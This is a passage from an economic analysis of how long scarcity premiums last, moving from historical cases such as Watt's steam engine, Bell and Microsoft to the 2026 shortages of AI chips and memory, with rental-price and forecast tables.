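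The argument that control paid for the invention is fairly strong here. Watt had run up debts and given up two-thirds of his patent to a financial backer before Boulton became involved. Boulton's other business was losing money, and Cornwall brought in more than 40 percent of the engine firm's business from 1777 to 1782. An ordinary patent of the time lasted fourteen years, so Watt's would have expired in 1783, only six years after the first Cornish engines. The partnership began within weeks of the seventeen-year extension, and Boulton might not have invested without it. But Watt had already invented the condenser by then, so the extension paid for developing and selling the engine.

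### Electric utility holding companies

American electric utilities usually had an exclusive right to serve their area, so a rival could not just put up a second set of wires. From the early 1900s, holding companies bought control of many utilities at once, and by 1932 the eight largest controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned industry.

They needed little money to do this. Suppose a utility has $100 million in assets, half paid for with voting shares and half with bonds and non-voting shares. Anyone who owns about half of the voting shares, worth $25 million, controls the utility. If a holding company raises that $25 million in the same way, $6.25 million is enough to control the holding company, and therefore the utility. With one more holding company on top, about $1.6 million controls everything below it.

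Holding companies collected dividends from their utilities and charged them for engineering, management and finance. Regulators generally let utilities charge customers enough to cover their costs, so a high fee could raise electricity bills while the utility's profit looked ordinary. State regulators found it hard to check fees charged by a company in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that one of its utilities sold across the state border.

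The size of the premium is uncertain. Federal investigators reported excessive fees and inflated asset values, but electricity prices were falling over the long run, so customers may have paid the premium through smaller price cuts. The holding companies also helped make power cheap by raising money for regional networks, as section four explained.

Many of these groups had borrowed heavily, and the Depression ruined some of them, including Samuel Insull's in 1932. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required most of the surviving groups to shrink to a single connected system and limited the number of companies stacked above a utility. The industry fought the law for years, but the Supreme Court upheld the breakup rules in 1946, and most of the breakups were finished by the mid-1950s.

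The law probably did more than the crash to end this form of control, since the surviving groups had no reason to break themselves up. But the breakup took about twenty years and left the local monopolies in place. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

### Bell kept its market after giving up its patents

The Bell System consisted of AT&T, its local telephone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business. AT&T regained its dominance by buying many of them and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. By 1956 it owned or controlled 85 percent of local telephone facilities and 98 percent of long-distance ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of the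 country's telecommunications equipment.

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for AT&T, and the case was settled in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and stay out of other industries.

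Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect on later inventions by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1949. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, but from 1955 to 1960 citations to Bell's patents were about 17 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Young, small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase.

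Four large companies that already had licensing deals with Bell, including General Electric and RCA, did not cite its patents more often after licensing became free. This is good evidence that free licensing caused the increase in other companies' citations, because a general boom in those fields should have affected these four too.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit targeted. A rival could now legally make equipment to Bell's designs, but Bell owned most of the telephone companies that might have bought it, and those companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. The published version of the study (2020) reports the same split between telecommunications and other fields.

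Bell's handling of the transistor suggests that access mattered more than price. Under pressure from the antitrust lawsuit, Bell began licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952, for a $25,000 advance on royalties. Citations to transistor patents rose from 1953 but hardly changed further when the royalties ended in 1956. The size of the rise, 52 percent, is less reliable than its timing, because the transistor was so unusual that no group of ordinary patents makes a very good comparison.

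Watzinger and colleagues report mixed results from studies of other cases. Follow-on invention rose by about 50 percent when courts struck down patents, though people tend to challenge the patents that block them most. Removing patents in biotechnology and chemistry increased it by 10 to 20 percent, and a study of gene patents found no effect.

Regulators limited Bell's rate of return, so its share price is a better guide to its premium than its profits. In early 1954, when a settlement without a breakup became likely, AT&T's shares rose about 11 percent relative to other large companies. Investors apparently thought Bell's hold on the telephone market was worth much more than the patents it was about to give up.

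That hold lasted until the government sued again in 1974. AT&T announced on 8 January 1982 that it would break itself up, and did so on 1 January 1984, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection*. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) describes a study that found patenting in the affected fields then grew 19 percent more than in comparable ones, an extra 1,000 patents a year. The number of important patents from Bell Labs did not fall. New technology also helped weaken AT&T's hold. MCI had begun to offer long-distance calls by microwave tower, but it needed regulators to force Bell to connect it to the telephone network.

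Bell is also the best-known example of a monopoly that paid for research. Its laboratories invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, and in 1950 they employed about 1 percent of American scientists and engineers. Free licensing did not noticeably reduce this work. Bell continued to spend a similar share of its revenue on research and filed only slightly fewer patents than expected. Other companies might react differently, because regulation gave Bell a fairly secure return and the settlement allowed it to charge for new patents.

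### Microsoft, Intel and the personal computer

Programmers prefer to write for the type of computer with the most users, and users prefer the type with the most programs, so one type can become a shared standard. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, argue that such a standard is very useful at first but can later hold back the whole technology. To replace it, a better design has to win over many users and programmers at about the same time. A single firm that owns the standard also chooses which improvements to make, and has little reason to make any that would weaken its position.

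They think invention can get around such a firm through what they call indirect entry. For this to work, the standard must leave some customers unserved, and those customers must spend enough to keep improving an alternative. The alternative must also be similar enough to eventually serve the original customers.

Bresnahan and Yin use IBM as an example of a bottleneck that eventually ended. By the 1970s, large companies were complaining that IBM's mainframe computers were expensive and slow to improve, but firms that competed with IBM directly had little success. Rivals instead sold smaller machines to scientists and engineers, then to smaller businesses. By about 1990, roughly fifteen years after the complaints began, these machines were good enough to replace mainframes. Bresnahan and Yin credit much of America's productivity growth in the 1990s to this change. Their evidence is mostly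 timing, however, and computer chips were also getting much cheaper in those years, which could explain some of the growth.

Until the early 1990s, leading firms in the personal computer industry often lost their position, as IBM did in computers and Lotus did in spreadsheets, and no firm controlled all the essential parts. Microsoft then gained control of the Windows operating system, the main office programs and the main programming tools. Intel's processors were also part of the standard, but Intel's position was weaker because Microsoft could use compatible chips from AMD and there was no other mass-market operating system for Intel's chips. After one dispute with Microsoft, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, said that Intel had "basically caved."

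Microsoft's operating profit was about half of its revenue around 2000, even after research costs. That is a rough sign that it charged a premium, since copying software costs almost nothing and rivals would normally push the price down.

The web browser was the biggest threat to Windows because programs that ran in a browser might work on any computer. Microsoft used its control over what came with new PCs to push aside Netscape, the leading browser company. Some people at Microsoft wanted to build on the web, but those who wanted to keep Windows at the centre won.

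New companies then built services that barely depended on Windows. Google's search engine ran on Google's own computers and needed only a simple web page on the user's. eBay, Facebook and the iPhone also served consumers first, while Microsoft's strongest hold was on offices. Bresnahan and Yin wrote in 2010 that some of these might eventually compete for office work, but saw no serious prospect of it yet.

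They thought it was too late for another company's browser to become dominant, but Google's Chrome overtook Microsoft's within a few years. This still fits their theory fairly well, because Google funded Chrome with money from consumer search. Many office programs now run in a browser, and people do much of their computing on phones that use neither Windows nor Intel's processors.

Microsoft has kept its premium. Windows still runs on most office PCs, and in 2024 the company's operating profit was more than 40 percent of its revenue, although much of that now comes from renting out computing and selling software subscriptions. Intel, which missed the phone market and fell behind in manufacturing, made an operating loss the same year.

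Courts did less than new technology to weaken the PC platform. An American judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. The settlement that followed required Microsoft to share some technical information with rivals, and the European Commission imposed a similar requirement in 2004. The lawsuits may also have made Microsoft more cautious about blocking Google, but that is hard to test.

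The argument that control paid for invention is weaker for the PC than for Watt's engine. Personal computers improved quickly in the 1980s, when no leading firm was safe for long. The hope of owning the next standard may have attracted some of the investment, but that doesn't show that the winner needed to keep control for decades.

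## How many years does the historical record suggest?

Premiums on memory chips halved within about three years. Premiums on skills took from under ten years to nearly forty to halve, and the American college premium was still near its peak in 2017. Where a single owner controlled the input, the premium lasted between about fifteen years and a century. All durations in the table start from the year the premium first appeared.

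| Input and start of its premium | Years to half | Years to zero | What ended it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM memory chips, 1987 | About 2 | About 2 | New factories | Fair: prices, not profits |
| DRAM memory chips, 2016 | About 3 | About 3 | New capacity and weaker demand | Fair: one firm's profits |
| Work horses, about 1914 | Under 10 | Under 10 | Peace, then tractors | Weak: size unknown |
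| Weavers of coarse cloth, about 1780 | Under 10 | Under 10 | More weavers | Fair |
| Weavers of medium cloth, late 1790s | About 20 | About 20 | More weavers, then the power loom | Good on dates, weaker on cause |
| Petroleum engineers, after 1997 | Under 20 | Unknown | Oil crash and more graduates | Weak after 2010 |
| Office workers, 1890 or earlier | 30 to 38 | Not by 1939 | High schools, after a war | Good from 1890 |
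| College graduates, about 1980 | Not by 2017 | Not by 2017 | Nothing yet | Strong |
| Watt's steam engine, 1777 | 10 to 20 | Under 23 | Failing mines, then expiry | Good: fee receipts |
| Electric holding companies, early 1900s | Unknown | 35 to 50 | A 1935 law | Weak: size unknown |
| Bell telephone equipment, 1880s | Unknown | About 100 | The 1984 breakup | Good on control, weak on size |
| Microsoft's PC platform, early 1990s | Not by 2024 | Not by 2024 | Nothing yet | Fair: profit margins |

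Hardly any of these premiums faded smoothly. The weavers of medium cloth kept theirs for most of the period and then lost it within a few years, which is why their two figures match. The premium's starting date is also uncertain. Allen dates the surge in their pay to the late 1790s, but when he calculates whether power looms were worth buying, he treats the premium as lasting 24 years, from 1793 to 1817.

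Allen also describes an older shortage that may have lasted much longer. Women spun yarn by hand at home, and by the end of the seventeenth century the wool industry had grown so much that their pay jumped. High pay was still making slow spinning machines profitable in the 1770s, more than seventy years later. The industry could no longer train more spinners because it already employed most of the women in the country. The size of the spinners' premium is uncertain, though, and the shortage came from growing sales of cloth rather than a new technology.

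### One fall in pay, several half-lives

Goldin and Katz found that American office pay fell from about 2.0 to 1.5 times production pay. The premium over production pay halved from 100 percent to 50 percent in about 38 years, which is its half-life.

Economists usually measure pay gaps in logarithms, which give a different answer. If a premium shrinks at a steady rate from p₀ to p₁ over t years, then:

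half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(p₀/p₁)

The log of 2.0 is 0.693 and the log of 1.5 is 0.405, so the half-life is 38 × 0.693 / 0.536, or about 49 years. The half-life is longer in logs because logs measure proportional changes. The office workers' relative pay fell by a quarter, from 2.0 to 1.5, and would have had to fall by a third from there to reach equal pay, so it had moved less than halfway.

The return on office workers' extra schooling fell from 26 percent in 1890 to 19 percent in the 1920s because the gap in schooling had narrowed. Subtracting this return leaves a premium of 74 percent in 1890 and 31 percent in the late 1920s. The same formula gives a half-life of 30 years.

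The estimated half-life depends even more on the starting date than on the formula. Female clerks lost about half of their premium between the eve of the First World War and the mid-1920s, which gives a half-life of 5 to 15 years. Counting from the well-paid army clerks of the 1850s gives about 70 years. The longer estimate is the better guide for a shortage that has just begun, while the shorter one is more useful once supply has clearly started to grow.

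Better data would help but would not settle this. Goldin points out that the 1940 census was the first to ask Americans about both schooling and pay, and many people exaggerated their schooling. About 31 percent of men born in 1910 claimed twelve years of schooling, but only about 23 percent could have graduated from high school.

### How soon do rivals arrive?

Individual cases are few, so evidence from many industries is useful. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long competitors took to enter the market after the launch of 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the decline mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to larger markets.

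*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by the economist Mansfield, who also found fast copying, with rivals imitating 60 percent of patented innovations within four years at about 65 percent of the original cost.

Entry by rivals is a poor measure of when a premium ends, and it can mislead in either direction. A market with no rivals may not have been worth entering. Sales of new products often stay tiny for years before they take off, and *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) reports that the wait ranges from a few years to several decades. The pioneer probably earned next to nothing in some of the 33 years around 1900.

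Once rivals arrive, however, the pioneer can stay ahead for a long time. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods and found that the second brand needed more than two decades to match the pioneer's market share. The profit advantage fades sooner. Boulding and Christen, as described by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their long-run costs were higher.

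Twelve to fourteen years is three or four times as long as the 3.4-year entry gap. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different businesses, and because a pioneer's profit often comes from its brand, which is not a bottleneck for anyone else.

### How fast do unusual profits fade?

Another group of economists has studied company accounts. Mueller began this work in 1977, and most later studies use some version of his equation:

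π(t) = α + λ·π(t−1) + a random shock

Here π is how far a company's return on its assets is above the norm for the economy, and λ is the share of a temporary gain that remains a year later. A λ of 0.5 therefore means a half-life of one year. Once temporary gains and losses have faded, π settles at α/(1 − λ), which may be well above zero.

Gschwandtner (2004), in *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, estimated equations of this kind for 88 to 137 American manufacturers in each of four periods of about twenty years. The average λ was 0.22 for 1950–72 and 0.04 for 1980–99, so temporary gains halved in less than six months in both periods.

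But the permanent part was large. Gschwandtner sorted the companies by their profits in the first three years of each period. From 1950 to 1972, the most profitable third started 39 percent above the norm and settled at about 15 percent above it. From 1980 to 1999, the top third started 106 percent above the norm and settled at 70 percent, so they never lost half of their lead.

Neither result is a good estimate of how long a bottleneck lasts. A λ close to zero mostly reflects year-to-year variation in profits. In 1970–90, more than 40 percent of the companies had a negative λ, which can happen when a company swings between profit and loss. The permanent part overstates the duration, because a premium that takes forty years to fade looks almost permanent over twenty. Gschwandtner also kept only companies that survived each period and whose profits moved around a stable level, which probably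 excluded many companies whose premium was steadily disappearing.

Other economists doubt that much of the profit is permanent. Jacobsen (1988) concluded that competition nearly always pulls returns back to normal eventually, although some companies can delay it. *Successful in the Long Run* (Hirsch, 2018) combined 36 papers and found moderate persistence. Journals seemed to favour results that showed persistence, so the true figure is probably lower. Rivals' inventions are one reason profits fall. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' descriptions of their technology with other firms' patents and found that profits fell significantly at companies more exposed to displacement by those inventions.

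Short premiums can also follow one another so closely that the owner's profits look permanent. Samsung earned high profits at the start of each new generation of DRAM, when it had few competitors, and used them to enter the next generation early, according to research that Lieberman and Montgomery cite. Prices would have fallen within each generation while Samsung kept its lead.

### Long shortages are easier to find

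Historians write about shortages that were long or ended dramatically, as the handloom weavers' did. Some inputs that were just as necessary left no sign of a large premium, including factory weavers, telephone operators and, after 1917, electric power. A list of famous cases therefore makes premiums look more common and longer-lasting than they were.

Suppose ten shortages occur, nine lasting two years and one lasting twenty. The average length is 3.8 years. But the long shortage accounts for 20 of the 38 total years of shortage, so a year picked at random from those 38 has a 53 percent chance of falling in it. Shortages picked this way last 11.5 years on average. People who study AI's shortages because they are happening now are picking them in much the same way, which is a reason to expect them to last longer than the average shortage.

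Studies of pioneers have a similar problem. Huff and Robinson's result applies to brands that survived. Golder and Tellis looked for forgotten pioneers in 36 product categories and found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, although Lieberman and Montgomery dispute how they defined some of the markets.

Unfinished cases, by contrast, make the typical duration look too short if we leave them out or treat them as having ended when the data did. The college premium and Microsoft's premium have each lasted more than thirty years so far, and we know only their minimum durations.

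Wars complicate the dates, because weavers, office workers and horses all lost much of their premium during or soon after one. Office pay would probably have fallen later without a war, but it is harder to tell whether weavers' pay would have.

Goldin argues that high pay for office workers helped set off the growth of American high schools. Barely 10 percent of young people graduated from high school in 1910, but about half did by the mid-1930s. This suggests that a country that expands schooling quickly needs about 25 years to make a new level of education normal. Britain was far slower, with only 15 percent of its 17-year-olds in school in 1962.

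### Should we expect AI's premiums to fade faster?

In Agarwal and Gort's data, the gap before rivals arrived fell from 33 years to 3.4 in about 77 years, halving roughly every 23 years. If that trend had continued, the gap would be about nine months in 2026.

That may be a reasonable guess for how soon competitors can copy an AI product, but it is a bad guess for how long its inputs stay scarce, because memory factories still take years to build and engineering degrees still take years to earn. The second memory shortage in the table came thirty years after the first and lasted at least as long.

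The trend toward faster entry may not have continued. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, found that companies lost their place among the leaders of their industry increasingly often for several decades after 1970, then much less often after 2000. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Jayakumar (2023) quotes a model in which the wider slowdown in American business is mainly due to knowledge spreading less easily from leading companies to the rest. Agarwal and Gort attributed faster entry mainly to knowledge spreading more easily, and that may have reversed.

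Technologies spread faster than they used to. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted a new technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the estimate to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

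| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 62 years. The rate is 5.7 percent for technologies invented after 1990, but the only ones in the data are three generations of mobile networks. The data also stop in 2023, so no measured 4G lag can exceed 14 years. Solar power and electric cars spread slowly although they are fairly recent, which suggests the speed-up applies much less to heavy equipment than to digital services.

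Faster adoption may make premiums larger, and it does not necessarily make them shorter. In the model in section two, faster growth in demand raises the standing premium even when suppliers are just as responsive. Demand for consumer goods has sped up. According to *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a household appliance or similar product that had reached 5 percent of American homes in 1946 took about 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual sales level. By 1980 that took 6.9 years, so its suppliers had half as long to expand.

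### Rough ranges for each type of input

The ranges below run from the first appearance of a premium to half its peak. They assume that demand eventually stops outrunning supply.

| Type of input | Years to half | What the range rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that several firms can make | 2 to 5 | One industry, memory chips. Horses fit loosely |
| Workers with a specialized skill | 5 to 20 | One well-measured trade, cotton weaving. Engineers support the lower half |
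| General education | 30 to 40 or more | One finished American case, and one still unfinished |
| Sole-supplier control | 15 to 100 | Four cases with different kinds of protection. Only Watt's has a direct record of the premium |

The range for specialized workers is the hardest to pin down. The estimate of six to twelve years for Canadian engineers in section two comes from a model, not from an observed premium that rose and fell. The record for petroleum engineers covers only the rise in their pay. The weavers' twenty years are well documented, but a modern country can train people faster than Lancashire could if it already has universities, and more slowly if it doesn't.

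How long equipment stays scarce depends on how long it takes to build, so a power station or a more complicated factory could keep its premium longer than a memory plant. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, studied five general purpose technologies and warned that the order of events in past cases does not show what caused what, or that a new technology will follow the same course. It is therefore safer to use the ranges to rule out durations than to predict them. The record gives no reason to expect a shortage of broadly educated people to clear within five years, or several competing manufacturers to keep an ordinary piece of equipment scarce for fifty years unless demand kept outgrowing supply.

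## Will chips and memory stay scarce for AI?

Memory will probably lose at least half of its premium between 2027 and 2030. Several firms can make it, all of them are building factories, and earlier memory shortages ended after firms built more factories. The premium on AI processors is harder to predict, because part of it comes from capacity that is slow to expand and part from companies that rivals have not managed to copy.

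### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that data centres buy and brings out a new generation about every two years. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design some for their own data centres. None of these companies manufactures its own chips. Most rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the designs onto silicon wafers in factories, or fabs. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs but have won little of this work.

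To print the finest circuit patterns, a chip factory needs an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which projects the pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sold about 50 a year from 2023 to 2025.

The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory space, so making more of one means making less of the other. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and the memory on a single base. TSMC does most of this too, with a method called CoWoS.

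| Step | Main suppliers | Rough time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, and cloud companies for their own use | 2 to 4 years for a new chip |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | 2 to 4 years for a new fab |
| Lithography machines | ASML | 1 to 2 years from order to delivery |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 to 4 years for a new fab |
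| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | 1 to 2 years |

A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The consultancy Deloitte says AI has also created heavy demand for advanced processors, packaging and lithography machines.

A finished chip needs all of these steps, and extra capacity at one can't make up for a shortage at another. Fusion Worldwide, a chip distributor, points out that a company with plenty of wafers still can't ship chips if it has no packaging capacity. Competing designs face the same limits. AMD's MI355X also comes from TSMC's fabs and carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so AMD's success would take profit from Nvidia without easing the shortage of memory or packaging.

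The test from section one was whether a rival with enough money and patience could supply the same product. For memory the answer is yes, since the Chinese company CXMT is already the fourth-largest DRAM maker. For lithography it is close to no, because ASML and its partners needed about two decades to get extreme ultraviolet machines into mass production. Yet being the only supplier does not guarantee the largest premium. ASML kept about a third of its revenue as operating profit in 2025, while Nvidia kept about 60 percent in the year to January 2026. ASML may hold back on price because a few big customers buy most of its machines.

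### Does an H100 cost more to rent than it did in 2023?

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has the longest price record of any current AI chip. Cloud companies rent it out by the hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about the price of one-year contracts, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the middle half of their answers for each period.

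The table also includes an estimate of the premium. If an H100 and its share of a server cost $35,000 and last five years, the hardware costs 80 cents an hour. Financing, electricity, space and staff add 55 cents, bringing the total to about $1.35 an hour.

| Period | One-year contract, $ per hour | Midpoint | Premium over $1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | 1.70 |
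| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 | 1.45 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2.15–2.45 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | 1.05 |

The premium halved in the second half of 2024, less than two years after the series begins. Any cost estimate between $1.00 and $1.60 puts the halving in the same half-year. The premium then tripled in the six months to April 2026. So AI has already had one chip shortage that faded about as fast as the memory shortages did, followed by another.

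Dwarkesh Patel's remark that the H100 costs more to rent than three years ago doesn't fit this series, in which the April 2026 price was about a fifth below that of early 2023. Later figures come from other measures, which disagree. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the trading platform Ornn had the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month before. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. By then the cloud company Nebius was asking $4.50 for short rentals, after an increase covered in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. By 28 November the price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

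An H100 probably cost about as much in late 2026 as in 2023, or a little less. Either is odd for a four-year-old chip, because newer ones do far more work per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

Rental prices rose more for newer chips. The B200, a later Nvidia chip, rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and then fell to $2.80, according to a Financial Times report summarized in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. In late November 2026 it cost $9.52. That last price comes from a different measure than the earlier two, but Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the same pattern in advertised prices between October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020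 to 2023, while older chips got cheaper. The mix of chips on offer changed, which probably exaggerates the rise for the newest group.

### Prices rose while supply grew 2.5-fold a year

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Few suppliers in the earlier sections expanded nearly that fast. Rents rose anyway, so demand at a given price must have grown even faster, producing the standing premium described in section two.

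SemiAnalysis attributes the jump in early 2026 to AI agents that write software, to image and video generation, and to expensive memory. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres. The memory shortage therefore also reduced the supply of computing. SemiAnalysis sells price data to investors and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from interest in the market, but its index also showed the earlier fall.

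This kind of premium could disappear quickly. If installed capacity kept doubling every nine months while demand stood still, and buyers used 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, rents would halve in nine months. There may already be signs of this. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late 2026. But in the last full week of November, EconoTimes reported that the H100, H200 and B200 were getting more expensive and only the B300, the newest of the four, was getting cheaper. A few weeks of mixed prices are too little evidence to tell whether the second shortage is ending.

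### Memory prices roughly quadrupled in 2026

Samsung raised its memory prices by 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which also gives a second-quarter forecast from the market research firm TrendForce. According to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), AI server demand should keep supporting memory prices in the third quarter, but prices should rise more slowly because pressure on the consumer market is growing and prices are already high. TrendForce expects DRAM price growth to slow after the fourth quarter (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

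| Quarter of 2026 | Rise in price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | Samsung's own figure for memory |
| Second | 58 to 63% | TrendForce forecast for DRAM |
| Third | 13 to 18% | TrendForce forecast for DRAM |
| Fourth | 10 to 15% | TrendForce forecast for DRAM |

Multiplying these four figures together puts the price at the end of the year at about four times its level a year earlier. This is rough because three of the figures are forecasts and the four don't all cover the same products. The cost of making a chip changed much less, so most of the increase is premium over that cost.

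Revenue also rose sharply. DRAM makers took in more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), while CSIS puts sales of all memory chips, including flash, at $165 billion for the whole of 2024. SK Hynix had already made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025, before most of these price rises. That was roughly half its revenue and more than double its 2018 peak.

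Yicai reports that price caps in long-term contracts cover nearly half of purchases, so not every buyer pays the full premium. Makers had also fixed HBM prices in longer contracts, so ordinary server DRAM has been more profitable than HBM since early 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Webull's *Why This Memory Chip Boom May Have More Staying Power*. That gives memory makers a reason to shift some capacity back to ordinary chips, which would slow the growth of HBM supply for AI processors.

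Memory is also taking up a growing share of the budgets of companies that build data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. Memory would then account for all of the growth in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, spending on memory would rise from 93 in 2026 to 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95.

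The forecast is probably too high, because Deloitte puts all servers together at about 60 percent of the cost of an AI data centre, and memory is only one part of a server. But even a smaller shift would matter because, unlike the work of Marshall's plasterers, memory is no longer a small part of the total cost, so buyers now have a strong reason to use less of it.

### Who expects the shortage to last?

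Memory sellers expect the shortage to last longer than others do. The forecasts below come from Fortune, CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, IDC (2026), EconoTimes, and Udinmwen's *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (2026).

| Who | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Willy Shih, Harvard Business School | The usual crash, with new fabs opening in late 2027 or 2028 | None obvious |
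| Counterpoint, a research firm | Prices level off around mid-2027 | Sells market data |
| TrendForce | Prices still rising through 2027, but slowly | Sells market data |
| Intel's chief executive | No relief until 2028 | Sells processors that need memory |
| IDC, a research firm | Shortage beyond 2027 in key segments | Sells market data |
| SK Hynix's chief executive | Demand still above supply in 2030 | Sells memory |
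| Adata's chairman | Another decade | Sells memory products |

Adata buys chips and turns them into memory modules and drives, so it gains when the chips it has in stock become more valuable. Customers who believe in a ten-year shortage are also more likely to buy now. SK Hynix has a similar reason to encourage customers to sign long contracts, though its spending fits its forecast, as it recently approved $38.3 billion of new factories.

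TrendForce's forecast for 2027 implies that prices will end that year 8 to 31 percent higher than they began it. If so, the premium won't start to fall before 2028. SemiAnalysis dates the start of the rise to several quarters before January 2026, or some time in 2025. Section seven's range of two to five years for equipment that several firms can make would then put the halving of the premium between 2027 and 2030. Most of the forecasts fit that range, except the one that the shortage will last a decade, and no earlier memory shortage lasted nearly that long.

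A premium this large could halve in a single bad year. If the price has risen from 1 to 4, and 1 was about the cost, the premium is 3, and it halves when the price falls 38 percent to 2.5. DRAM prices fell by more than that in 1996.

### New factories could bring a glut

In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reported in July that a rally in memory companies' shares had stalled because investors feared a glut. Castellano (2026) writes for an investment site in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that the danger will come when the new plants start production. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) at CSIS names both present shortages and future overcapacity as risks.

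A memory factory takes two years or more to build, which is long enough to make each swing bigger than the last if suppliers respond as fast as those in section two's illustration. The companies are also ordering many factories at the same time, at record prices.

Hoarding makes an overshoot more likely. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which pushes prices up further. Those orders will disappear once prices stop rising. A few customers also account for much of the demand. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI reserved up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, about 40 percent of world output. If a customer that size halved its plans, suppliers would have to find other buyers for a fifth of the world's DRAM.

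### Do cheaper models reduce the need for chips?

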